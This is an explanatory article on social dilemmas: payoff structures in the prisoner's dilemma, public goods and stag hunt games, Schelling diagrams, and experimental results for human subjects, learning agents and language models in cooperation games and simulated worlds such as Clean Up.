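# Incentives in multi-agent games that set individual payoff against group welfare

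## What does it mean for a game to set individual payoff against group welfare?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the choices open to each of them, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of choices. A payoff is whatever a player receives, such as points, tokens, money, or the reward signal that trains a learning program. Group welfare is the sum of all the payoffs. In many games, a player's payoff and group welfare rise and fall together, but in a social dilemma, a player can raise its own payoff by a choice that lowers the others' combined payoff by a larger amount. If all the players choose that way, they all end up with less than if none of them had. Fishing fleets and flatmates who share a kitchen both face this problem. In *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, Fatima, Jennings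 and Wooldridge point to the same structure in biological and computational systems.

Researchers commonly measure group welfare as the plain sum of payoffs, as Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) do in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. This sum ignores distribution, so it is the same whether four players hold 32 tokens each or one player holds all 128. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, also warned that some totals mean little, because the same illness can be a relief to one person and a horror to another. Tokens that everyone can exchange for the same amount of money at least avoid this second problem.

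### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players. The mathematician Albert Tucker made up a story about it for Stanford psychologists, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells a version of it. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. A suspect who stays silent cooperates with the other suspect, and one who confesses defects.

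Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put these numbers on it, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But if both players defect, each gets 1, while each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

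Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both players defect, one who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. If both cooperate, one who switches to defection rises from 3 to 4, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it because the definition ignores joint changes. Here, two defectors would each rise from 1 to 3 if they switched together.

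A Nash equilibrium also does not always predict how people will play. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flood and Dresher saw the game as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash, who had introduced the concept, replied that behavior over a hundred linked rounds does not show what would be rational in a single one. The argument for defecting also assumes that each player cares only about its own payoff, and a player who puts some value on the partner's payoff may sensibly cooperate.

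### A public goods game with four players

With more than two players the standard example is the public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides, without knowing what the others will do, how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and pays it out in four equal shares, including to players who put nothing in. Everyone also keeps the tokens they held back. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran a game with exactly these payoffs, which fit in one line:

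payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions together

The 0.4 is the multiplier divided by the number of players, 1.6 / 4. Economists call it the marginal per capita return.

If all four players contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens, grows to 128 and pays 32 to each. If nobody contributes, each player is left with 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps its tokens, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors end with 24 each and the free rider with 24 + 20 = 44. Compared with full cooperation, the free rider gains 12 tokens and each of the others loses 8, so total welfare falls from 128 to 116.

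A player who contributes one token gets 0.4 back, and so loses 0.6. The other three players receive 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so the group as a whole gains 0.6. These amounts are the same whatever the others contribute, so a player who counts only its own tokens loses on every one it gives. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to contribute nothing.

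Individual payoff and group welfare conflict only when the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives this general condition and has language models play a related game with the same 20 tokens and the same multiplier. If the multiplier is below 1, contributing destroys tokens, so the group is better off when nobody contributes. If there are four players and the multiplier is above 4, each token returns more than one token to its giver, so even selfish players contribute. Within those bounds, the incentive to free ride can still be quite weak. In an example from CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, four farmers decide whether to pay towards an irrigation system. When the other three pay, a farmer called Kim ends up with 22 if she pays too and 24 if she does not.

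### Three conditions, and two reasons to defect

Willis and colleagues require a social dilemma to meet three conditions. The group must do better when an agent cooperates than when that agent defects. Each agent must be better off defecting in at least some circumstances. And every agent must prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. The four-player game meets all three conditions. Each player who contributes fully adds 12 tokens to the group's total, each player who contributes nothing gains 12 tokens by doing so, and each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes fully but only 20 if no one contributes.

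The words "at least some circumstances" allow for games that differ considerably from the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can have two separate reasons to defect, which researchers call greed and fear. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) defines both as differences between payoffs, without reference to emotion. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates, and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a partner who defects, compared with defecting too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each is worth one point (4 − 3 and 1 − 0). In larger groups, there is greed if defecting yields more than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear if it yields more when few do. In the four-player game, a player whose three partners all contribute gets 44 by holding back and 32 by contributing, so greed is worth 12. If the partners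 all hold back, the player gets 20 by doing the same and 8 by contributing alone, so fear is also worth 12.

The stag hunt has fear without greed. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either of them can desert and catch a hare. In the version of Leibo and colleagues, the hunters get 4 each if both stay with the stag. One who deserts gets 3 and leaves the other with 0, and if both desert they get 1 each. Nobody gains by deserting a loyal partner, since 3 is less than 4. But a hunter who expects to be deserted does better to desert as well. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one at 4 each and one at 1 each, and which of them the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other. If a hunter puts the chance of a loyal partner at p, staying pays 4p on average and deserting pays 3p + (1 − p). Staying is better once p is above one half. (There is a mirror image, the game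 of chicken, with greed and no fear: defecting on a cooperator pays, but mutual defection is the worst result of all.)

The difference affects how someone can help the group. Schelling noted that in some situations, people will keep to the better set of choices once they confidently expect everyone to do so. Other situations need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. Reassurance can be enough in the stag hunt, which is the first kind of situation. It doesn't help in the four-player game, because a player who is certain that the other three will contribute still gains 12 tokens by holding back.

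Definitions of a social dilemma differ on some borderline games. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the stag hunt, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. Two hare hunters get 6 in total, and if one switches to stag alone, the total falls to 3. This game satisfies the inequalities Leibo and colleagues use to define a social dilemma, but it fails the first condition of Willis and colleagues, because one agent's cooperation can lower group welfare when the other does not cooperate.

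### Giving too little and taking too much

The four-player game is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives something up to provide a resource that everyone shares. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this type with commons dilemmas, in which a personal benefit tempts an individual to deplete a shared resource. Failure leaves the group with too little of the good in the first type and a used-up resource in the second. A familiar example of a commons is a pasture open to all, where each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else. Simulated examples include Clean Up, a public goods dilemma in which agents neglect a polluted river, and Commons Harvest, a commons dilemma in which they strip an orchard.

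A game of taking from a shared pool can have the same payoffs as the contribution game. The pool starts with 80 tokens, each of the four players can take up to 20, and whatever remains is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Leaving a token in the pool is then equivalent to contributing one. *Social Dilemmas*, an early review by the psychologist Dawes, discussed the two forms as "give some" and "take some" games.

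Real commons usually have different payoffs, however. Everyone benefits equally from a public good, including those who contributed, but when some herdsmen graze less, the grass they leave mostly feeds the cows of those who don't. So the temptation to overgraze grows as others hold back. The group's total payoff is highest at some point short of total restraint, since a pasture that nobody uses feeds no cows. Calling every act of restraint "cooperation" is therefore misleading, because restraint beyond that point makes the group poorer.

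### How to read a Schelling diagram

A two-by-two table cannot hold a game with many players. Schelling's replacement was a graph with two lines. The horizontal axis counts how many of the other players cooperate. One line gives a player's payoff from cooperating at each count and the other gives the payoff from defecting. For the four-player game, with every player contributing either 20 tokens or none, the points are these:

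| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from contributing | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Payoff from keeping | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |

A graph of a player's payoff against the number of other contributors has two parallel straight lines that rise to the right, with "keep" always 12 tokens above "contribute". The player's own decision determines which line they are on, and the other players' decisions determine how far along it they are. When one of four contributors quits, the quitter moves from the lower line to the upper one and goes from 32 tokens to 44, while each of the remaining three moves one step left along the lower line and drops from 32 to 24.

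In the picture, the "keep" line is higher at every point, so keeping is dominant. Both lines rise by 8 per step because each contributor adds 8 to every other player's payoff. The dilemma is that each player does better by keeping, yet everyone earns more if all contribute (32, the right-hand end of the lower line) than if all keep (20, the left-hand end of the upper line).

Schelling also identified the size of the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if everyone else free rides, which is three in this game. Two contributors get 16 each, less than the 20 they would have had if nobody contributed, but three get 24 each. They may well resent the fourth player, who gets 44, but they are still better off than with no pool at all. Schelling drew the average payoff across the whole group as a dotted line. In this game, it rises by 3 with each additional contributor, from 20 with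 none to 32 with all four.

The gap between the lines can vary. In Schelling's whaling example, the lines spread apart because the more the others restrict their catch, the more there is for a captain who stays out of the agreement. When members share the cost of a lighthouse, the lines draw together because each new member makes joining cheaper. The lines can also cross. Suppose the four-player pool pays out only if all four contribute, and otherwise the contributed tokens are lost. A player who keeps their tokens then earns 20 however many others contribute. A player who contributes earns 32 if all three others do too, and nothing otherwise. The "contribute" line therefore starts below the "keep" line and ends above it. No player gains by switching alone when everyone keeps or when everyone contributes, so both outcomes are equilibria and the game is a four-player stag hunt.

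### Where the ideas come from

Schelling began with an example from ice hockey. After Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a stick, *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets. One player said that it was foolish, but that he didn't wear one because the others didn't. Many players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and the same player thought nobody would mind a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Schelling called this an "inefficient equilibrium", and he thought the prisoner's dilemma was only one type among many.

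Economists meanwhile studied public goods in the laboratory, and by the mid-1990s the literature was large enough for a handbook survey, Ledyard (1995), in *Public Goods*. Laboratory games attract experimenters because they set every payoff themselves and therefore know it. Fehr and Gächter told their subjects that the game would last exactly ten rounds, called the public good a "project" to avoid loaded language, and in some sessions reshuffled the groups every round. Giving a token to near-strangers in the last round costs 0.6 and cannot earn a later favor. In that round, in the version without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects contributed nothing, and the others gave little. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* reports that many published experiments have found this decline from early cooperation into free riding. Still, at least a quarter of the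 subjects gave away something that a pure money-maximizer would have kept. They may have cared about others, or they may have been confused about the rules. By the time the National Academies published *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), how far people take others' welfare into account had become a central research question.

The same volume reports an old complaint that early work on the prisoner's dilemma revealed little about life outside the laboratory. Leibo and colleagues objected more specifically that the game reduces cooperation to a single choice, whereas in real life people cooperate through long courses of action, to varying degrees, while seeing only part of what others are doing. In 2017 they therefore introduced sequential social dilemmas, simulated worlds in which learning programs have to work out how to cooperate or defect as well as whether to. When they reduced two of these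 worlds to payoff tables, both were prisoner's dilemmas, but a change that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other.

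## How do the payoff numbers decide what cooperating costs?

In a public goods game, the multiplier r and the number of players n settle both what a contribution costs and what it is worth. A contributed token returns m = r/n, the marginal per capita return, to its giver, so contributing it costs 1 − m. The group as a whole gets r back for it and so gains r − 1. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, both amounts happen to be 0.6, but they move apart as soon as r or n changes:

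| Players (n) | Multiplier (r) | Marginal return (m) | Private cost (1 − m) | Group gain (r − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

In a group of four, raising r reduces the giver's net loss from each contribution and increases the group's gain. If r stays at 1.6 while the group grows from 4 to 16, a token still adds 0.6 to the total, but the giver's own return from it, m, falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so the giver's net loss rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If r instead rises with group size to keep m at 0.4, the giver's net loss stays at 0.6 and the group's gain becomes much larger. The claim that bigger groups cooperate less is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how m changes.

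The dilemma disappears at m = 1, where the multiplier equals the number of players. Below that, m also determines the size of Schelling's smallest group whose members gain by contributing while everyone else free rides. If k players contribute a token each, each of them gets km tokens back, so they gain only if km exceeds 1. That takes two contributors at m = 0.8, three at m = 0.4 and eleven at m = 0.1.

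*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) defines m as the benefit a player gets from moving one token into the pool, divided by the cost to that player. Multiplying the payoff from every token by ten therefore leaves m unchanged.

### Temptation and risk with two players

For two-player games, researchers usually write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) sets R to 1 and P to 0 and describes the rest of the game with two numbers, the temptation Dg = T − R and the risk of exploitation Dr = P − S. These are greed and fear again, on a scale where mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by one point. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs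 of 4, 3, 1 and 0, greed and fear are each one point, but mutual cooperation beats mutual defection by two points, so both are 0.5 on this scale.

If the partner cooperates with probability p, defecting pays more than cooperating by

p × Dg + (1 − p) × Dr

Temptation (Dg) therefore matters most to a player who expects cooperation, and risk (Dr) matters most to one who expects defection. Lowering Dg protects existing cooperation, while lowering Dr makes it safer to start cooperating. If both are positive, defecting is better at every p. In the stag hunt, Dg is negative and Dr is positive, so the better choice depends on p.

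In a public goods game where every token counts the same, temptation and risk both equal 1 − m per token. Dividing by the group gain, r − 1, puts them on the same scale as Dg and Dr. With four players, the result is 1 when the multiplier r is 1.6 and about 0.09 when r is 3.2. This doubling of the multiplier makes the dilemma eleven times weaker by this measure, because 1 − m falls to a third of its earlier value while r − 1 nearly quadruples.

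Weng and Lee cite earlier findings that cooperation responds more to Dr than to Dg, but their experiment cannot test this because it keeps the two equal. They placed 900 learning agents on a grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors and a single neural network chose every agent's actions. Cooperation collapsed as the agents explored more, trying actions that looked worse in order to learn about them. The collapse was deepest where the payoffs most favored defection. With the same payoffs, it was less severe when ten separate networks controlled the agents, so the payoffs alone did not determine how much cooperation the agents learned.

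### Thresholds, unequal returns and sunk investment

With a threshold, m is no longer a single number, because a contribution returns a great deal if it completes the project and nothing if the group falls short or the project was already complete. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du et al., 2026) tests language models on two games of this kind. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one volunteer among three players is enough. With a benefit of 4 to everyone and a cost of 1.5 to each volunteer, a lone volunteer ends with 2.5 instead of nothing. If someone else has already volunteered, a second volunteer loses 1.5 and adds no benefit. The equilibria without randomizing have exactly one volunteer, which is also the best result for the group. All three players want the job done, but each would rather someone else did it.

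The other game, Assurance, has no free riding. Each of three players either takes 3 points, whatever the others do, or joins a project that gives each joiner 3.6 points if enough players join and zero if they don't. If the project needs all three, joining yields more on average than staying out only when the chance that both others join is above 3/3.6, or 83 percent. With a success payoff of 3.15, that threshold rises to 95 percent. A small reward for success can therefore make the project fail even without free riding.

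Unequal returns can cause a different problem, in which full contribution leaves some players worse off than no contribution. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) held the group's total return constant in groups of four and varied how much of it went to each player. Suppose, in the four-player game with 20 tokens each, two players have an m of 0.6 and two have an m of 0.2. Full contribution still produces 128 tokens, but the favored players get 48 each and the others get 16 each, which is less than the 20 they started with. The game therefore no longer meets the requirement that everyone prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

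Inequality can also get a public good started. Suppose one player has an m of 1.1 and the other three split the remaining 0.5. The first player contributes its 20 tokens out of self-interest and ends with 22. The other three free ride, contributing nothing, and end with about 23.3 each. The group total is 92, compared with 80 in the equal game's equilibrium. In *Reward inequity can promote both public goods production and free riding*, Padget, Radford and Higginson (2026) likewise find that unequal rewards can have both effects in a game-theoretic model.

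Some projects pay only after a long investment. In a game from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten language-model agents each receive 20 tokens per round, and a project pays nothing until their contributions total 800. It then pays every agent 40 tokens in each remaining round, whether or not anyone keeps contributing. If all ten agents give everything, they reach the threshold in four rounds, and each recovers the 80 tokens it contributed after two rounds of payments.

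Suppose one agent gives nothing and the other nine give everything until the project unlocks, which takes five rounds. The free rider saves 80 tokens and loses one payment of 40, so it ends up 40 ahead. Each of the other nine loses a payment of 40 and gives up another 20 tokens, for a combined loss of 540. Because the agents don't know where the threshold is, an agent who stops early can't tell whether it has delayed the project by one round or kept it from unlocking at all.

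*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* has two small language models play a similar game, which its abstract calls a phase-transition public goods game because returns start only after the group has contributed enough. The paper reports that Llama3-8B reached the profitable stage, while Qwen2.5-7B drifted into free riding and stayed stuck. Promises with exact numbers helped much more than vague slogans, and mixed populations were more likely to escape the deadlock. External incentive schemes could fail during the building phase, when resources were scarce. The abstract attributes the difference between the models to Qwen's stronger reasoning, but a comparison of one model of each kind is weak evidence for this, since the two differ in many other ways.

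### Do people contribute more when m is higher?

For players who care only about their own tokens, theory predicts zero contributions at every m below 1. If the players know how many rounds there are, this holds in every round. Nobody gains by giving in the last round, so giving in the round before cannot encourage later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

People don't behave this way. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, tested groups of 4 and 10 with m at either 0.3 or 0.75. The multiplier r is 3 both for four players at 0.75 and for ten players at 0.3, so comparing those two conditions shows the effect of a larger group when r is fixed. The groups of 4 contributed 50 percent of their tokens and the groups of 10 contributed 29 percent. When m stayed at 0.3, however, the larger groups gave more than the smaller ones,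 29 percent against 13. At 0.75, group size made little difference. Isaac and Walker concluded that larger groups free ride more when their size lowers m, and they found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone.

Isaac and colleagues then ran 87 further experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Most of the students earned extra course credit instead of cash, and most sessions ran over weeks. Groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. The private cost cannot explain this difference, since it does not depend on n when m is fixed. The group gain might, because it grows with n. At m = 0.3, a token contributed in a group of 100 costs the giver 0.7 and returns 30 to the group. A model in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* also predicts that contributions rise with group size when m is constant,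 though it predicts the reverse for a many-player prisoner's dilemma.

A later meta-analysis of 27 experiments and 711 groups also found that a higher m raised contributions. Most experiments had compared only two or three values of m, so van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020), in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions*, tested twelve, from 0.367 to 0.833, with 648 people in groups of three that changed every round. Contributions rose steeply up to an m of about 0.55, then more slowly, and leveled off above 0.7 at around 63 percent of the tokens, even though at the highest m players lost only a sixth of each token they contributed. Contributions also declined faster when m was low. Over ten rounds, they fell from 38 to 17 percent at the lowest m, but only from 68 to 61 percent at the highest.

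Doubling m had no clear effect on contributions, however, in a large experiment where people decided only once. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024) put people in groups of four and set m at 0.4 or 0.8. People contributed between 40 and 50 percent of their tokens on average, and doubling m changed that by −0.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −6.4 to 5.0). It also did not change what people expected others to give. Van den Berg and colleagues did find a weaker effect of m in the first round, but their participants had already played two practice rounds and knew that more rounds would follow.

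One way to reconcile the results is that m affects giving largely through experience. People may start out giving about the same amount whatever the return, then cut back faster where giving costs them more. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* offers some support for the learning part of this explanation. It found that people moved toward the choice that maximized their income even when the other players were computers choosing at random, and even at m = 0.8, where a mistake costs little. But learning doesn't explain all of the evidence, since Struwe and colleagues also cite single-decision prisoner's dilemma experiments in which cooperation rose strongly when mutual cooperation paid more.

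### How language models respond to the same numbers

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a language model play ten rounds with multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9. With three players, m is 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97. In both English and Vietnamese, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large cooperated more as the multiplier rose, roughly as people do. The equilibrium for purely self-interested players is zero cooperation at all three values, although Huynh and colleagues call the results consistent with game theory.

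The same researchers multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the best choice unchanged. GPT-4o defected more at low stakes, while Mistral Large defected more at high stakes. These results are hard to interpret because the paper describes the payoffs as rewards in one place and as penalties in another, and the switch reverses which option counts as cooperation.

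*COOPSHIFT* is a much larger test of payoffs. Its researchers took seven families of small open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and compared three stages of training in each. A base model has learned only to predict text. A fine-tuned model has also learned from demonstrations of good answers. What they call an aligned model has then had further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of one model played each other for 200 rounds, with instructions giving a 99 percent chance of another round, so defecting could in principle cost a player future cooperation. The public goods games had 3 or 5 players and four values of m. With the last forty rounds visible, Liu and colleagues found these contribution rates, in percent:

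| Stage of training | m = 0.4 | m = 0.5 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.2 | 57.1 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 33.7 | 35.4 | 38.6 | 43.2 |
| Aligned | 31.4 | 35.6 | 38.7 | 42.2 |

Models from the later stages contribute less at every m, and their contributions change more with m. Base models hardly react when the private cost triples from 0.2 to 0.6. Their high contribution rate may therefore be weak evidence of generosity, since a model that mostly ignored the payoffs would produce a similar row.

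Changing m alters the private cost and the group gain together. *COOPSHIFT* also includes a donation game that separates them. Each of three players can pay a cost c to give a benefit b to each of the other two, so raising b increases the benefit to others without changing the giver's cost. When the total benefit rose from 1.1 to 2.4 times the cost, the donation rate rose only from 8.7 to 11.7 percent for aligned models and from 13.4 to 15.9 percent for fine-tuned models. This suggests that the models weigh their own cost more heavily than the others' gain, though a weak response would be hard to detect at rates this low. In Assurance, where there is no temptation, models at all three stages joined the project between 70 and 87 percent of the time.

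*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer visible history also tended to erode cooperation, in tests of seven models on four games. *COOPSHIFT* examined where in training this effect gets stronger. On average over six games, increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 in fine-tuned models and 11 in aligned models. Among base models, cooperation rose in five of the seven families. So most of the increase in the effect appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any training on preferences or rewards.

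This may be because one defection stays visible, the partner reacts to it, and neither side goes back to cooperating. A further test in *COOPSHIFT* shows that the record matters even when it doesn't affect the payoffs. The researchers told models that the current round of a public goods game was the last, so withholding a token earned 1 − m more than contributing it, regardless of earlier play. Showing the models records of earlier play still lowered contributions by about 16 points in fine-tuned models and 12 in aligned ones, though the effect varied widely across model families.

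These results may not carry over to stronger models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models, with or without step-by-step reasoning, consistently defect in social dilemmas played only once. If a model never contributes, researchers cannot measure how it responds to m.

### When a better payoff removes the better equilibrium

Changing a payoff can also change which behaviors are equilibria without changing the group's best behavior. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, study two foragers on a line of sites. One end holds a known reward worth 1 per step. The other end, d steps away, holds an undiscovered reward worth R per step. Foragers at the same site split the reward. Each forager chooses only its exploration rate, the probability of moving randomly instead of heading for the best reward it has found.

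If R is 2.1 and travel is ignored, a pair with one forager at each end collects 3.1 per step. If the forager at the near end moves to the far end, it gets half of 2.1, or 1.05, which is slightly more than the 1 it got before. But the other forager's share drops from 2.1 to 1.05, and the pair now collects only 2.1. If R were 1.9, the forager would get only 0.95 by moving, so it would stay. Raising R above 2 therefore changes the equilibrium, even though the pair collects more by splitting up whether R is above or below 2.

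Travel and random moves complicate the full model. With d = 4 and R = 2.1, there are two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, both foragers explore, and in the other, one explores while the other stays. When both explore, they collect 84 percent of the payoff from the best equilibrium. Foragers who adjust their exploration rates in small steps still reach the equilibrium where both explore from 83 percent of starting points.

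When one forager stays and the other explores, their combined payoff is what they would get if both stayed, plus R times the expected time the explorer spends at the far reward, with later time counting for less. That time depends on the explorer's rate, the distance and how far ahead the foragers look, but not on R, so the socially best exploration rate for this arrangement is the same at every R. If R is high enough, however, the pair does better when both explore. At R = 2.15, a slightly larger far reward, the arrangement with one stayer is no longer a Nash equilibrium, and the pair loses the equilibrium with the higher combined payoff.

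## How is the conflict built into a simulated world, and how is it checked?

In a public goods game, the experimenter sets the multiplier and so knows exactly how much a player loses by contributing a token. The designer of a simulated world can't do this. In Clean Up, agents walk around a grid, turn and fire a beam, and they earn a point for each apple they eat. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the designer attaches rewards to physical events, not to strategies. The program therefore contains no number for what an agent earns by cooperating.

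A full payoff table is impossible to write out because, with eight possible actions per step, an episode of 1,000 steps allows 8 to the power of 1,000 sequences of actions, a number with 904 digits. No single step counts as cooperation either. Cleaning the river means walking to it, then aiming and firing repeatedly, and an agent can do this for ten steps or five hundred.

Agents also have to learn how to cooperate. Most start out acting almost at random, and one that never learns to clean can look just like one that has learned to free ride. A group may do badly because of its incentives or because its agents failed to learn, and a good check has to distinguish these causes.

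### The rules of three worlds

In Clean Up, the river and the orchard lie apart on the map. Waste keeps appearing in the river, and the more of the river it covers, the more slowly apples grow. With the settings that McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used for learning agents, the chance of an apple regrowing in any one step is

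0.03 × (0.32 − polluted share of the river) / 0.32

The chance that a new apple grows is 3 percent when the river is clean, 1.5 percent when waste covers 16 percent of it, and zero when waste covers 32 percent or more. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but they get no reward for doing so. The map also keeps them from eating apples while they are at the river. Cleaning benefits the group through the growth rule, since new apples go to whoever reaches them first. In Hughes and colleagues' version, each episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat.

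In Commons Harvest, apples grow in patches, and an empty spot regrows only if other apples hang nearby. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sets the chance of regrowth per step at 2.5 percent with three or more apples within two squares, 0.5 percent with two, 0.1 percent with one and zero with none. If nothing else changes, the average wait is therefore 40, 200 or 1,000 steps, and a patch that agents have stripped bare never recovers. An agent that cooperates gives up the apple it leaves hanging, but empty spots nearby regrow faster, and any agent can harvest the new apples.

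This temptation grows with the number of agents sharing the orchard. Willis and colleagues trained agents for their own reward alone, adding one agent at a time. With two to four agents, the agents kept the orchard productive in all five training runs. With five to seven, they quickly ate all the apples and nothing could regrow. The regrowth rule was the same throughout, but each agent in the larger groups bore a smaller share of the damage from overharvesting.

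Externality Mushrooms puts the conflict directly into the scoring. In the version Willis and colleagues used, five agents choose among mushrooms that pay as follows:

| Mushroom | Payoff to the eater | Payoff to each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

Eating a green mushroom instead of a red one gives the eater 0.6 fewer points and the group 1 more. Eating a blue one instead of a red one gives the eater 1 point less and the group 2 more. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones, which gives agents a way to punish. Eating a mushroom also makes more of the same color grow. Without that rule, the game would look like as clear a dilemma as the four-player public goods game.

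### From behavior to a Schelling diagram

To check a world like these, researchers reduce the countless ways of playing to two kinds of policy. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does given what it observes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain some policies that cooperate and some that defect. Researchers do this by training agents on different rewards, by restricting what some agents can do or, with language models, by prompting.
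2. Mix the two kinds in every proportion, from no cooperators to all cooperators, and run each mixture several times.
3. Average the payoffs of cooperators and defectors in each mixture, and plot them as a Schelling diagram.
4. Test whether the points satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma.

With five agents and two policies, a payoff table has 32 cells, while the diagram needs only ten points because it counts cooperators regardless of which agents they are.

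Let C(x) be a cooperator's average payoff when x of the other agents cooperate, and D(x) a defector's. For five agents, the test of Hughes and colleagues requires that mutual cooperation yield a higher payoff than mutual defection, C(4) > D(0), and than cooperating alone, C(4) > C(0). Defecting must also yield a higher payoff than cooperating, D(x) > C(x), either when few others cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

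The definition of Willis and colleagues also requires each additional cooperator to raise group welfare, which the same points can test. If k of n agents cooperate, the group's total is

W(k) = k × C(k − 1) + (n − k) × D(k)

For three contributors in the four-player public goods game, this gives 3 × 24 + 44 = 116 tokens, as before.

### What could bias the two kinds of policy

The first step leaves researchers the most freedom. Besides the two studies above, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, ran the check on language models, in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules that the models had to discover. The methods differ considerably:

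| Study | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, Clean Up | Get a small group reward in training | Cannot clean |
| Hughes and colleagues, Commons Harvest | Cannot pick apples where few remain | Can pick any apple |
| SocialJax | Train on the group's total reward | Train on their own reward |
| OpenSocialJax | Read a prompt to care about the whole group | Read a prompt to care only about their own score |

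Restricting agents' actions ensures that their behavior matches their label, but it can also decide part of the result in advance. If no agent can clean a river that starts out full of waste, mutual defection yields no apples, so mutual cooperation does better if the cooperators eat any at all. Fear is also almost impossible, because a lone cooperator can't eat fewer than zero apples. Without the restriction, a selfish agent might sometimes clean. Willis and colleagues saw this in a recording of agents trained only for their own reward. Three of them cleaned at the start, left for the orchard when apples appeared, and returned to the river only when growth stopped.

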